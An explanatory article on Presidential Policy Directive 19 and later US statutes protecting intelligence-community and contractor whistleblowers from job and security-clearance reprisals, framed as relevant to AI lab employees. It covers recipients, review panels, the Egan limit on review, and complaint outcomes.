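# Presidential Policy Directive 19 and whistleblower protection for AI lab employees

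## What does PPD-19 forbid, and how is a complaint decided?

Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information*, is an order that President Barack Obama gave to US government agencies on October 10, 2012. It forbids managers in the intelligence community from punishing employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels. The intelligence community consists of the agencies and units, such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. PPD-19 also forbids officials anywhere in the executive branch from punishing an employee for such a report by taking action against their security clearance, the official finding that a person may have access to classified information. Either kind of punishment is called a reprisal, and a report that the rules protect is called a protected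 disclosure.

The directive applies to government staff and does not mention AI. It interests people who want to protect AI lab employees because, in both settings, evidence of a danger is often secret and the employer controls that evidence as well as the employee's job.

### The gap before 2012

Most federal civil servants who report wrongdoing rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, the Congressional Research Service's 2014 briefing for Congress, explains that under this law an employee who suffers a reprisal can bring a claim before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes. The Board can put her in the position she would have held without the reprisal and award back pay. If she loses, she can appeal to a federal court.

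Intelligence employees had no such claim. The 2010 version of Section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code excluded five agencies by name: the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It also excluded any other agency or unit that the president found mainly did intelligence work.

Congress had tried to deal with this once before, in the *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998*. It found that fear of reprisal "may have impaired the flow of information" to its intelligence committees. Under the act, an employee of an agency or its contractor can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if so, send it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the committees.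 If the inspector general fails to forward the complaint or forwards it inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly, but only after notifying the agency head and following the head's security instructions. Courts may not review what the inspector general or agency head does in this process.

Official sources differ on whether the 1998 Act also protected employees from retaliation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a web page for employees, describes a right under the Act "to be free from retaliatory actions". The Congressional Research Service found no express ban on retaliation in the Act and no explicit remedy. The Act's wording favors the Research Service's reading. It makes a reprisal one more "urgent concern" that the employee may report to Congress, and refers to older inspector general laws for the ban itself.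 An employee whose agency fired her for complaining could therefore report the firing to Congress by the same route as her original complaint.

Congress went a little further in 2010, when it created an Inspector General of the Intelligence Community and forbade reprisals against employees who complained to that office. But Congress gave no guidance on how to apply the ban, as the analyst Michael DeVine (2024) notes in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*.

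Advocates hoped that a 2012 bill to strengthen the Whistleblower Protection Act would extend it to intelligence staff, but the version the House passed on September 28 did not cover them. Angela Canterbury of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Post (2012) that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, had held up the bill until its sponsors removed the intelligence provisions. Rogers's committee staff did not respond to the newspaper. The administration had said a year earlier that it would consider executive action if Congress stayed deadlocked, and Obama signed PPD-19 twelve days after the House vote.

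### Who may report what, and to whom

The directive takes its list of reportable wrongs almost word for word from the civil service law. An employee may report a violation of any law, rule or regulation. She may also report gross mismanagement, gross waste of public money, an official's abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of these wrongs, but she does not have to be right. A report of danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a law.

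The audience is much smaller than in the civil service law. Section 2302 protects "any disclosure" of such wrongs unless a law forbids it or an executive order requires secrecy, so an ordinary civil servant can take unclassified evidence to a newspaper. PPD-19 has a closed list of recipients instead:

- a supervisor in the employee's direct chain of command, up to the agency head
- the inspector general of the employee's agency
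- the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence community
- the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community
- anyone whom these officials have designated to receive such reports

That list does not include journalists, and it applies to unclassified as well as classified information. Steven Aftergood noted in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (2012), the day after the signing, that the directive does not authorize disclosing classified information to the press or the public. Intelligence staff who do so generally have no protection from retaliation or prosecution, according to the Congressional Research Service.

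Congress is also missing from the list. The directive protects a report to Congress only if it follows the statutory procedures that the directive cites, chiefly those enacted in 1998. These procedures also limit what an employee can report. Under the 1998 definition, an urgent concern had to be a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity involving classified information, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for an earlier report. Differences of opinion about policy did not count. An employee who reported dangerous wiring in an office block to her inspector general could claim the directive's protection, but she probably could not if she reported it to a senator.

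After the first report, filing a reprisal complaint, lawfully taking part in an investigation of one, and cooperating with an inspector general's audit also count as protected disclosures, unless the employee unlawfully reveals classified information in the process. The directive doesn't define "employee", and the Congressional Research Service read it as excluding people who work for contractors.

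### Jobs and clearances

Section A of the directive concerns personnel actions, meaning decisions about a person's job, and covers only employees of intelligence agencies and units. Managers there may not dismiss, demote, suspend or transfer employees, or lower their performance rating, because of a protected disclosure. They also may not let the disclosure affect decisions about pay, awards or career-building training, or order a psychiatric examination because of it. Threatening any of these actions is also a violation, as is withholding a promotion or anything else the employee would otherwise have received.

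Section B concerns security clearances and applies much more widely, because it binds officials in every executive branch agency. In *Presidential Policy Directive on Whistleblowers Draws Criticism*, Linda Lewis (2012) found nothing that clearly covered clearance holders outside the intelligence community, but she seems to have overlooked how broadly this section applies.

Clearances need their own rule because an agency can end a career by revoking one. An analyst who loses her clearance can no longer read the material she analyzes, and other employers in the field will also want her to have one. Her agency may never need to dismiss her. If it does, it can cite the missing clearance as the reason, and a tribunal will barely examine why she lost it.

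The last point comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, who was not a whistleblower, worked as a laborer at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy fired him, and Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

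The Court held 5–3 that the Board could not examine whether the Navy had been right about the clearance. The Board could examine whether there was cause for the removal, whether the Navy had in fact denied the clearance, and whether Egan could have moved to a post that did not need one. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". He reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, and that an outside body without the expertise cannot sensibly second-guess it. The standards of proof also conflict, because agencies grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubts count against the applicant, whereas the Board makes an agency prove its case on the balance of the evidence. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that an employee could now lose his job over false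 allegations and have no right to a hearing on them.

A manager who fires a whistleblower for making a report may have to defend the firing, but a manager who gets the whistleblower's clearance revoked can cite *Egan*. Courts still apply the decision this way. *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court had rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials stalled his clearance in retaliation for discrimination complaints. The court treated *Egan* as a limit on what judges may review, though not as a bar to their jurisdiction.

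Constitutional claims may be possible. In December 2025 a district court ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents clients in national security cases. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge distinguished the merits of a security judgment, which courts may not second-guess, from the way the government revoked Zaid's clearance, which involved no individual process. The government appealed, and the appeals court heard argument on May 14, 2026, according to the Knight Institute, which filed a brief supporting Zaid.

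*Egan* restrains tribunals and judges, but it doesn't stop a president from giving orders to the officials who decide on clearances, which made a directive convenient. The Court left room for Congress to provide for outside review, but the executive branch has disputed how much power Congress has here. The Law Library of Congress's *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) records a Justice Department official telling a Senate committee in 2003 that the president's power over clearances was "exclusive". A directive let Obama act without first settling that dispute.

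### One complaint, step by step

Suppose an engineer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency finds that the fire suppression system in a building full of staff has failed its last three tests, and that managers recorded the tests as passed. She tells her supervisor, then the agency's inspector general. Both are approved recipients, and she reasonably believes that people are in danger. Two months later, her supervisor gives her a poor evaluation and moves her to a job with almost no duties. The security office then suspends her clearance.

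She can complain about the evaluation and the transfer under Section A, and about the clearance under Section B. Both complaints go to her agency's inspector general, who must review them and decide whether the officials broke the directive. The review of the job actions must follow the practice under the civil service law as far as possible. The clearance review must fit into the agency's ordinary appeals process for clearances.

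If the inspector general finds in her favor on everything, he may recommend that the agency return her, as nearly as practicable, to the position she would have been in without the reprisal. This can include reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees and compensatory damages, to the extent existing law allows. But he can recommend only that the agency reconsider her eligibility for a clearance.

The recommendation then goes to the agency head, whose only duty is to "carefully consider" it. The head may then reject the findings.

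If he does, the engineer can ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community for an External Review Panel, which the Inspector General may decline to convene. The Inspector General chairs the three-member panel and picks the other two members from the inspectors general of the CIA and the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The inspector general of the agency that handled the first review cannot sit. The panel has 180 days to complete its work and may rely on the file alone, without hearing witnesses.

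If the panel also sides with her, it too can only recommend action, and its recommendation goes to the same agency head who turned down the first one. He must carefully consider it and, within 90 days, tell the panel and the Director of National Intelligence what he has done, but he is allowed to answer that he has done nothing. If he does not answer, the Director must notify the president. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community also reports each year on the panels' findings and the agencies' responses to the Director and, "as appropriate", to committees of Congress. The pressure on an agency head who refuses to act therefore comes from his superiors and perhaps from Congress, and the engineer can do little to create it herself.

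The deadlines cover only the end of this process. Under them, the panel's review and the agency's answer can take up to 270 days in total. The directive sets no deadline for the agency's own review, where the engineer has to start, or for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to decide whether to convene a panel. Since the engineer must exhaust the agency's process before she can ask for a panel, an agency that never finishes its review can keep her from getting one.

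### Exclusions and the missing right

Section A does not protect FBI staff, because the directive does not treat the FBI as an intelligence agency. The wording of Section B, however, is broad enough to cover their clearances. The FBI has a separate whistleblower law, and Obama told the Attorney General to report within 180 days on how well the rules under that law worked. Section A also excludes members of the armed forces, who have their own statute, and people in posts that the agency head had already designated as confidential or policymaking.

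The directive also exempts certain national security dismissals, made under a handful of statutes that let senior officials remove people by a special procedure. One is section 7532 of Title 5, under which an agency head's decision is final and the Merit Systems Protection Board cannot review it. The employee does get written charges and a hearing inside the agency, so Joseph Orr overstates the power when he describes it, in *Where We Stand on President Obama's "Policy Directive" on National Security Whistleblowers*, as one to fire any whistleblower at will. For the exemption to apply, the directive also requires the responsible official to decide personally that the normal procedures would not be consistent with national security, and to notify the inspector general promptly. But the agency head makes that decision, and the employee cannot contest it under the directive.

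Agencies had 270 days, until July 2013, to certify that they had a review process, and the process applied only to actions taken after certification. Lewis worried that this gave agencies an incentive to retaliate before they certified.

The clause that drew the most anger is in Section G, at the end of the directive. It says the directive gives nobody a "right or benefit" that a court could enforce against the government, its agencies or its staff. Presidents routinely close their orders with such language. Here it means that if the hypothetical engineer's agency ignores her complaint or skips the review, she cannot use the directive to take the agency to court. A later president could also revoke the directive unilaterally, as the Congressional Research Service observed.

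### How people took it in 2012

The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group whose associated attorneys litigate whistleblower cases, attacked Section G the next day. *National Security Whistleblowers Not Effectively Protected by New White House Directive* (Orr, 2012) quotes its executive director, Stephen Kohn, as saying that the clause "renders the Directive toothless". Kohn feared that employees would take risks because they wrongly believed they were protected. The group also expected Congress to use the directive as an excuse not to legislate.

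The Project On Government Oversight viewed the directive much more favorably. In *President Obama Issues Landmark Directive for National Security and Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, Canterbury wrote that it was "not a panacea" but "begins to fill a large void". She valued the ban on reprisals involving security clearances, the list of remedies and the outside panel, but said that much would depend on the procedures agencies wrote. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, another advocacy group, took a position between the two. He told the Washington Post that the president had made a "landmark breakthrough", but his organization warned that the agencies writing the rules were the ones whistleblowers regularly accused of retaliation.

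Canterbury and Kohn largely agreed about what the directive did, and both knew that no judge would enforce it. Kohn thought an unenforceable promise was dangerous to the people who relied on it, while Canterbury thought a presidential ban with a review process was better than nothing, which was what Congress had offered. Canterbury has the stronger case if the directive is compared only with the law before 2012. The Center argued in its longer critique that the directive left employees worse off, because inspectors general could already take their complaints and report to the agency head, but the Center overlooked the outside panel and the ban on clearance reprisals.

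The Center's objection to the final decision-maker, which Lewis also raised, is harder to answer. The head of an agency has the authority to revoke a clearance, and under the directive that same person decides whether the revocation was improper. Reprisal complaints from FBI employees are handled differently. As Orr pointed out, officials elsewhere in the Justice Department investigate and hear them, and the Deputy Attorney General makes the final decision instead of the FBI's director. FBI agents also handle secrets, so the need to protect classified information cannot by itself explain why the CIA's director should make the final decision on complaints against the CIA.

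Both supporters and critics wanted Congress to pass a law. Canterbury asked it to put the directive's protections into statute, protect disclosures to Congress unconditionally, and protect the employees of federal contractors. Obama had left out the last two.

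## Were contractors left out, and what did Congress add?

PPD-19 protects contractors only in part, though people often say it left them out. For example, a consulting firm might place a systems administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA). The firm employs her, and the government decides whether she may hold a clearance. PPD-19 does not stop the firm from firing her for making a report, but on the better reading it forbids officials to take away her clearance for making one.

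### Who counts as an employee

The directive protects "employees" without defining the word. The rest of the text suggests fairly clearly that its protection against job reprisals covers only government staff. Section A protects an employee "serving in" an intelligence agency or unit, and a lawyer could argue that the administrator serves in the NSA, no matter who pays her. But the section binds only officers and employees of government agencies, so a manager at the firm could fire her without violating it. The passage on the External Review Panel also refers to job reprisals suffered "while an employee of a Covered Agency", but it sets no such condition for reprisals involving clearances.

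On clearances, however, the text suggests that contractors are protected. The White House defined eligibility for access by citing two executive orders. Executive Order 10865, from 1960, deals with "safeguarding classified information with industry", and there would be little reason to cite it if Section B protected only government staff. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, defines "employee" to include contractors.

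Many early readers missed this, including the Congressional Research Service. Canterbury described the clearance rule as protecting "any federal employee". The executive branch read it more broadly. Intelligence Community Directive 120, issued in 2014 and last updated in 2016, contains the instructions for carrying out PPD-19. According to DeVine, it covers contractors when the reprisal affects a clearance but not when it affects a job. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later developed a training course on the directive, and its *Whistleblower Training Fact Sheet* lists contractors among the course's intended audience.

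The federal inspectors general's joint website also has a guide, *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, which tells employees of contractors and grantees that PPD-19 protects their clearances. The guide is less reliable on what they may report and to whom, because its lists match the general law on federal contractors. The recipients it lists include the Government Accountability Office, courts and any member of Congress. PPD-19 names none of these as a recipient, so a contractor's employee who followed the guide could make a report that the directive does not protect.

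Even where Section B applies, it may not protect the administrator's job. Suppose the NSA revokes her clearance because she went to its inspector general, and the firm then dismisses her because she can no longer do the work. If the NSA later restores her clearance, the directive still gives the agency no power to make the firm rehire her.

### Could Snowden have used official channels?

The gap became a public dispute in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing classified documents about NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden had given to journalists. Snowden worked at the NSA as an employee of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. He said that official channels offered no protection to contractors like him. Obama told reporters that August that he had signed an order protecting intelligence whistleblowers well before the leaks, and that Snowden had had other ways to raise his concerns.

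Contractors' employees could also use the 1998 Act's route to Congress. But that Act has no clear ban on reprisals, and Obama's order did not bind Booz Allen, Snowden's employer. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) later said that when Snowden went to the press there were "no protections against retaliation" for intelligence contractors' employees.

That is right about jobs but slightly too broad about clearances, where contractors had some protection, though it was of little use at the time. Agencies' review processes were not due until July 2013, and Directive 120 did not exist yet. In the spring of 2013, Snowden would have had to infer his protection from a cross-reference to a 1960 executive order. Obama was right that Snowden could have reported his concerns internally, but wrong to suggest that PPD-19 would have protected him if he had. None of these rules protects giving classified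 documents to the press, which is what Snowden did.

### The laws Congress passed

By then Congress had written a strong law for contractors' employees but excluded intelligence work from it. Congress passed three sets of protections between 2013 and 2018. The table shows each as first enacted and lists the rules on jobs and clearances separately where they differ.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Who enforces it |
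|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 (January 2013) | Employees of civilian agencies' contractors, subcontractors and grantees, except in intelligence work | Gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or lawbreaking connected with a federal contract or grant; gross waste of federal funds; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, company staff who handle misconduct | The agency head, after an inspector general's investigation; then a federal court |
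| Title VI, jobs (July 2014) | Employees of intelligence agencies, except the FBI | Violations of federal law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, a substantial and specific danger | The Director of National Intelligence, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, the agency's head or inspector general, the congressional intelligence committees and their members | The president |
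| Title VI, clearances (July 2014) | Employees of any executive agency, including the FBI | The same, but mismanagement must be gross | The Director of National Intelligence, the agency head, an inspector general; Congress through the 1998 procedure | The agency, then the Director of National Intelligence on appeal |
| Section 110, jobs (January 2018) | Employees of intelligence agencies' contractors, subcontractors and grantees | The same as for clearances, expressly including colleagues' unauthorized access to secrets | The same as for Title VI jobs, with the contracting agency's head and inspector general | The president |

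Congress passed the 2013 law, section 4712 of Title 41, as a four-year trial in that year's defense authorization act and made it permanent in 2016. An employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. The agency head can then order the company to reinstate her and pay her what she lost. If the agency head refuses, or does nothing for 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

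The law has a wide exclusion for intelligence. It does not apply to intelligence agencies, and it does not protect an employee of an agency's contractor if her report concerns an intelligence activity or information she learned while working on the agency's contract. A contractor's electrician who finds dangerous wiring while working in an NSA building is therefore not protected if she reports it, even though the wiring is not secret. Congress passed a parallel rule for defense contractors in the same act, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, but that rule has the same exclusion and does not protect her either.

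### Title VI: different rules for jobs and clearances

In July 2014 Congress put much of PPD-19 into statute through Title VI of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014. Title VI, like Section A of the directive, did not protect contractors' employees.

The rule on jobs improved on the directive by letting government employees take a concern directly to a member of a congressional intelligence committee, without going through the 1998 procedure. It also let them report mismanagement that was not "gross".

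In other ways the statute protected less than the directive. Congress left ordinary supervisors off the list of people who could receive protected reports. The directive protected a CIA analyst who told her boss about a problem, but the statute did so only if the head of the CIA had designated her boss to receive such reports. Congress also left out the directive's express ban on ordering a psychiatric examination as a reprisal, and it created no complaint procedure, leaving enforcement to the president. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Title VI did not appear to strengthen protection against job reprisals.

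Congress did create an appeal procedure for clearances, in section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. An employee has 90 days to appeal within her agency. An inspector general investigates and reports to the agency head within 180 days, unless the inspector general decides in writing that more time is needed or the employee agrees to an extension. PPD-19 had set no deadline for this stage.

The employee must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the decision about her clearance. The agency can still win by showing that it would probably have made the same decision anyway. The statute requires reviewers to give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat when they decide that question, so an agency that can describe a plausible concern has a large advantage.

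If the employee wins, the agency "shall" take corrective action, whereas under the directive it only has to consider a recommendation. Compensatory damages are capped at $300,000. If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, who must notify the intelligence committees of any order on the appeal.

The statute also requires the executive branch to let employees keep their government employment while they appeal, as far as practicable. But an employee cannot appeal a suspension of up to a year during an agency investigation, and the agency head can extend that period by certifying an imminent threat to national security. The engineer in the earlier example, whose security office suspended her clearance, might have to wait a year before she could use the statute. Congress preserved remedies under other rules, so she could still try the directive, which covers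 "any action" affecting a clearance.

Congress kept the directive's exemption for certain national security dismissals and made part of it easier to use. Under Title VI, the official does not have to rule out the normal procedures and generally needs to find only that the dismissal is "in the interest of the United States". But the agency must report the dismissal to the intelligence committees within 30 days.

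### Section 110 reaches the company

Congress extended whistleblower protections to intelligence contractors in Section 110 of the *FISA Amendments Reauthorization Act of 2017*, which became law in January 2018. The act also renewed the Section 702 surveillance program. POGO credits Snowden with first revealing abuses in that program.

Section 110 bars a contractor's managers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for a protected disclosure. It also makes explicit that the clearance rules in Title VI cover contractors' employees at every agency. ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*, a handout of the relevant laws, marks the rule on contractors' jobs "NEW IN 2018", which supports Snowden's account of contractors' legal position in 2013.

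The original version suited company employees poorly because it protected reports to recipients such as agency heads and members of Congress, but not to anyone at the company. An administrator who first told her own manager, as most people would, had no protection for that conversation. A separate rule for FBI contractors protected reports to a direct supervisor but not to Congress.

The rule also made it possible for an agency to arrange a reprisal. A company may not punish an employee merely because an agency official asks it to, but it may do so if the official gives a "nondiscretionary directive" within his authority. If an NSA official with that authority ordered the firm to remove the administrator from her post, the firm could comply, and in 2018 Section 110's ban on job reprisals did not bind the official.

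Enforcement disappointed advocates most. A 2017 House bill to renew the surveillance program included protections for contractors' employees but no means of enforcing them. The leaders of the House Judiciary Committee then proposed an amendment that POGO's Liz Hempowicz said would give "a clear right for a whistleblower to challenge retaliation". The law that Congress eventually passed leaves enforcement to the president. The administrator at the NSA therefore has to rely on whatever procedure the president provides, while the electrician at an ordinary civilian agency can sue her company.

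### Changes since 2018

Congress has revisited these rules several times. In December 2019 it put the External Review Panel into statute, in section 3236 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The panel now has 270 days to complete a review instead of 180, and its chair can also choose members from the inspectors general of four more intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The annual report must now go to the congressional intelligence committees, whereas PPD-19 required this only "as appropriate". Convening a panel is still optional, and its findings are still only recommendations.

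Congress made its largest revision in March 2022. It added supervisors to the lists of recipients, banned threats of job reprisals as well as actual reprisals, and extended the ban on punishing contractors' employees to agency officials. An official who orders a company to punish someone for a protected disclosure now violates the statute, although the company may still obey a nondiscretionary order. The revision also protects job-related reports that an employee makes "during the normal course of duties", which matters to auditors and safety staff whose job is to find problems. In December 2022 Congress added to the recipients the head of the employing contractor and company supervisors responsible for the subject of the report.

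Congress also changed how complaints reach it. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Donald Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community had found that the complaint was an urgent concern, but Justice Department lawyers disagreed. DeVine recounts that Congress later gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. It also dropped the requirement that an urgent concern involve classified information.

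Congress last amended the rule on jobs, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (section 3234 of Title 50), in December 2024 and made only small changes. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, a Senate bill for fiscal 2026 would have removed the $300,000 limit on damages in clearance cases. However, the table of contents for the intelligence division of Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists no section on whistleblowers.

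None of these amendments lets an intelligence whistleblower sue over a reprisal. Section 3234 does not provide for lawsuits, and section 3236 provides only for review by the panel. By its terms, section 3341(j) does not "permit or require judicial review" of agency actions under it or create a private lawsuit over the merits of a clearance decision.

A right to sue under another law may not help much if the case depends on a clearance. The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, allows employees to sue over retaliation. In *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, the law firm Jenner & Block describes a federal appeals court's refusal to hear such a claim from a contractor's former employee, and places the ruling within a wider trend of courts extending *Egan*. If Congress gave the NSA administrator a right to sue, she might therefore be able to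 use it if the firm fired her outright, but not if it fired her because she had lost her clearance.

### Is PPD-19 still in force?

PPD-19 appears to be in force in December 2026. It has no expiry date, presidential directives normally remain in effect when a new president takes office, and no public revocation is known. However, presidents do not have to publish directives or revocations, so it could have been revoked without an announcement.

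If a president revoked PPD-19, the statutory bans and the External Review Panel would remain. Employees with clearance complaints would still have the appeal that Congress created in 2014. Employees with job complaints would be more exposed, because Section 3234 requires the president to provide for enforcement that follows the civil service rules as far as possible, but sets up no procedure itself. An employee also has to exhaust whatever procedure the president provides before she can ask for a panel. A president who revoked PPD-19 without replacing it would be neglecting a legal duty, but an employee who had lost her job would have no obvious way to make him perform it.

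## Has it protected people in practice?

As far as public records show, PPD-19 has seldom led to a finding that an agency punished a whistleblower. But nobody publishes a complete count of complaints and outcomes, and the largest set of figures comes from a review that the government stopped before the inspectors finished it.

### 190 complaints, one upheld

In October 2016 the office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community began to review how six agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, handled reprisal complaints. According to internal memos from the review seen by The Daily Beast, a news site, the agencies' inspectors general received 190 complaints from 2010 through 2016 and investigated 61. They rejected 57 of those and upheld one, at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), after 742 days. The other three were presumably unfinished.

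The CIA, the NSA and the DIA received 168 of the complaints and investigated 44 of them, about a quarter. The other three agencies investigated 17 of their 22. Referrals may explain some of the gap, since the CIA passed 21 of its 62 complaints to other offices, mostly to the one that handles discrimination.

The inspectors concluded that PPD-19 appeared to have "no impact" on reprisal investigations. The published numbers can't confirm that, because they start three years before agencies had to have a review process and don't separate the earlier years from the later ones. The inspectors' account of how the offices worked is more informative. Investigators were unsure what standard of proof applied, and most agencies' manuals barely covered reprisal. Inspectors general were also judged mainly on how much money they saved, while a successful reprisal complaint could cost the government back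 pay and legal fees. Rob Johnson, a former deputy in the office that ran the review, said that some agencies had not interviewed witnesses they should have.

Wayne Stone, the office's acting head, halted the review in April 2017 after learning that one of the six inspectors, a CIA officer using the alias James Pars, was suing the CIA over an alleged reprisal. Johnson agreed that Pars should not have been on the team, but said that one inspector could hardly have biased a report based on numbers that others could check. According to a memo of a planning meeting, the office's general counsel had pushed in the other direction, urging a quick review affirming that PPD-19 worked so that the next president would keep it. Given these possible biases, the report's counts are more trustworthy than anyone's conclusions about them.

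Pars's case shows how an agency can block an appeal by not ruling on a complaint. He complained to the CIA's inspector general in April 2015 and still had no ruling when he sued in December 2016. Without a ruling, he could not ask for an External Review Panel. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss his lawsuit, citing the directive's clause that it creates no enforceable rights.

### Later figures and the queue for a panel

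Later figures are scattered but look similar. The DIA Office of the Inspector General published eight reprisal reports in the six months to September 2020 and upheld one complaint. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists six reprisal investigations completed between October 2025 and March 2026. The office rejected five complaints and partly upheld one, from an employee who alleged unpaid work and two denied promotions. Four of the six investigations have 2023 case numbers, so they probably took about two years or longer.

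The best official data on delays cover complaints of every kind. *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined six intelligence inspectors general. They received 5,794 complaints in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations. Closed cases took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office. The 87 cases still open in August 2019 had been open for an average of 589 days.

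GAO also found that three of the six offices did not consistently document that they had notified people who complained of reprisal. Notification matters because an employee has only 60 days from the agency's final written decision to request a panel. The offices accepted GAO's recommendations and have since carried out most of them.

Few employees' appeals have reached a panel. By December 2016 the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community had received about 18 appeals and convened one panel. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025) lists ten new requests from employees in the six months to March 2025. In that period the office closed three requests and sent one case back to the agency for more work, and no panel issued a decision.

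A year later the office was evaluating 28 requests, at least 23 of which had been pending for six months or more. One panel was still waiting for members. Under procedures issued in 2013, the staff had 45 days to write a memo for the inspector general, who then decided whether to appoint a panel, according to Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016). The office reviewed the panel program after a former employee alleged that an official had improperly refused to convene a panel. In February 2026 Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, moved the program to his legal office, saying this would make decisions more timely.

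### The finding against the NSA's watchdog

The first panel upheld a complaint against George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general. An NSA employee had called the Pentagon inspector general's hotline to report overspending at a conference in Nashville. John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon who took the complaint, told Government Executive that officials in his office then revealed the employee's identity to Ellard. According to the complaint, Ellard retaliated by denying the employee an assignment in his investigations office.

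Ellard was meanwhile defending the official channels in public. At Georgetown University in 2014 he said that Edward Snowden "could have come to me".

Because Ellard was the accused, the Pentagon's inspector general handled the first review and did not substantiate the complaint. The employee appealed to Charles McCullough, then Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. McCullough convened a panel but stepped aside as its chair because he had once worked for Ellard. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, took over and chose his counterparts from the CIA and the Treasury to join him. The Project On Government Oversight's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation*, which broke the story in December 2016, describes the panel's three options: accept the Pentagon's finding, send the case back, or investigate it themselves. The panel investigated, interviewed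 witnesses, and after eight months concluded in May 2016 that Ellard had retaliated.

Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, put Ellard on leave and proposed to fire him. The employee said the NSA was working on a remedy and that the PPD-19 process had been "critical to my success personally and professionally". The whistleblower lawyers Andrew Bakaj and Mark Zaid wrote in *New Case Proves Intelligence Community Whistleblowers Have Protections* (Just Security, February 2017) that the case could be a "watershed moment".

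But Ellard had appealed to the Secretary of Defense, Ash Carter, who left office without deciding. In July 2017 the Pentagon told Patrick Eddington, an analyst at the Cato Institute, that Ellard "continues to be employed by NSA". Eddington's *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (2017) blamed Carter's successor, James Mattis, for overruling the panel. Ellard's lawyer then sent Eddington a fuller account, which Eddington published in the Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017). The lawyer said that the office of an assistant secretary of defense had reviewed the case, found that Ellard played no part in the decision about the assignment, and called the panel's evidence of a retaliatory motive "circumstantial and speculative". Ellard was by then teaching at the National War College.

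Eddington sided with the panel, partly because the Pentagon inspector general's office faced retaliation allegations of its own. Those allegations are a reason to doubt the first review, but they don't show that the panel was right. Neither the panel's report nor the memo clearing Ellard is public, so outsiders can't tell who weighed the evidence better.

The case shows how hard it is to find a neutral judge inside this system. An NSA employee would normally take a reprisal complaint to the NSA's inspector general, who here was the alleged retaliator. If Crane is right, the office that reviewed the complaint instead had itself exposed the employee. Three inspectors general from other departments and agencies reached a different conclusion, but the final decision on Ellard's job went back to the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

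The case may also have reduced support for the directive among the officials who had to apply it. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, the former inspector general's son, told The Daily Beast that inspectors general had expected the first case to be against a manager and disliked that it was against a fellow inspector general.

### Why so few complaints succeed

A low success rate could mean that most claims are weak, and some clearly are. In one case that the Intelligence Community Inspector General closed in the six months to March 2025, an employee of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency claimed that eight personnel actions were reprisals for a protected disclosure, but five of them had happened before the disclosure. Employees facing dismissal also have a reason to describe an ordinary dispute as a reprisal.

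Weak investigations would produce the same low rate, and the halted review found signs of them. Agencies also have an advantage in arguing that they would have made the same decision without the disclosure, because they usually hold the relevant records.

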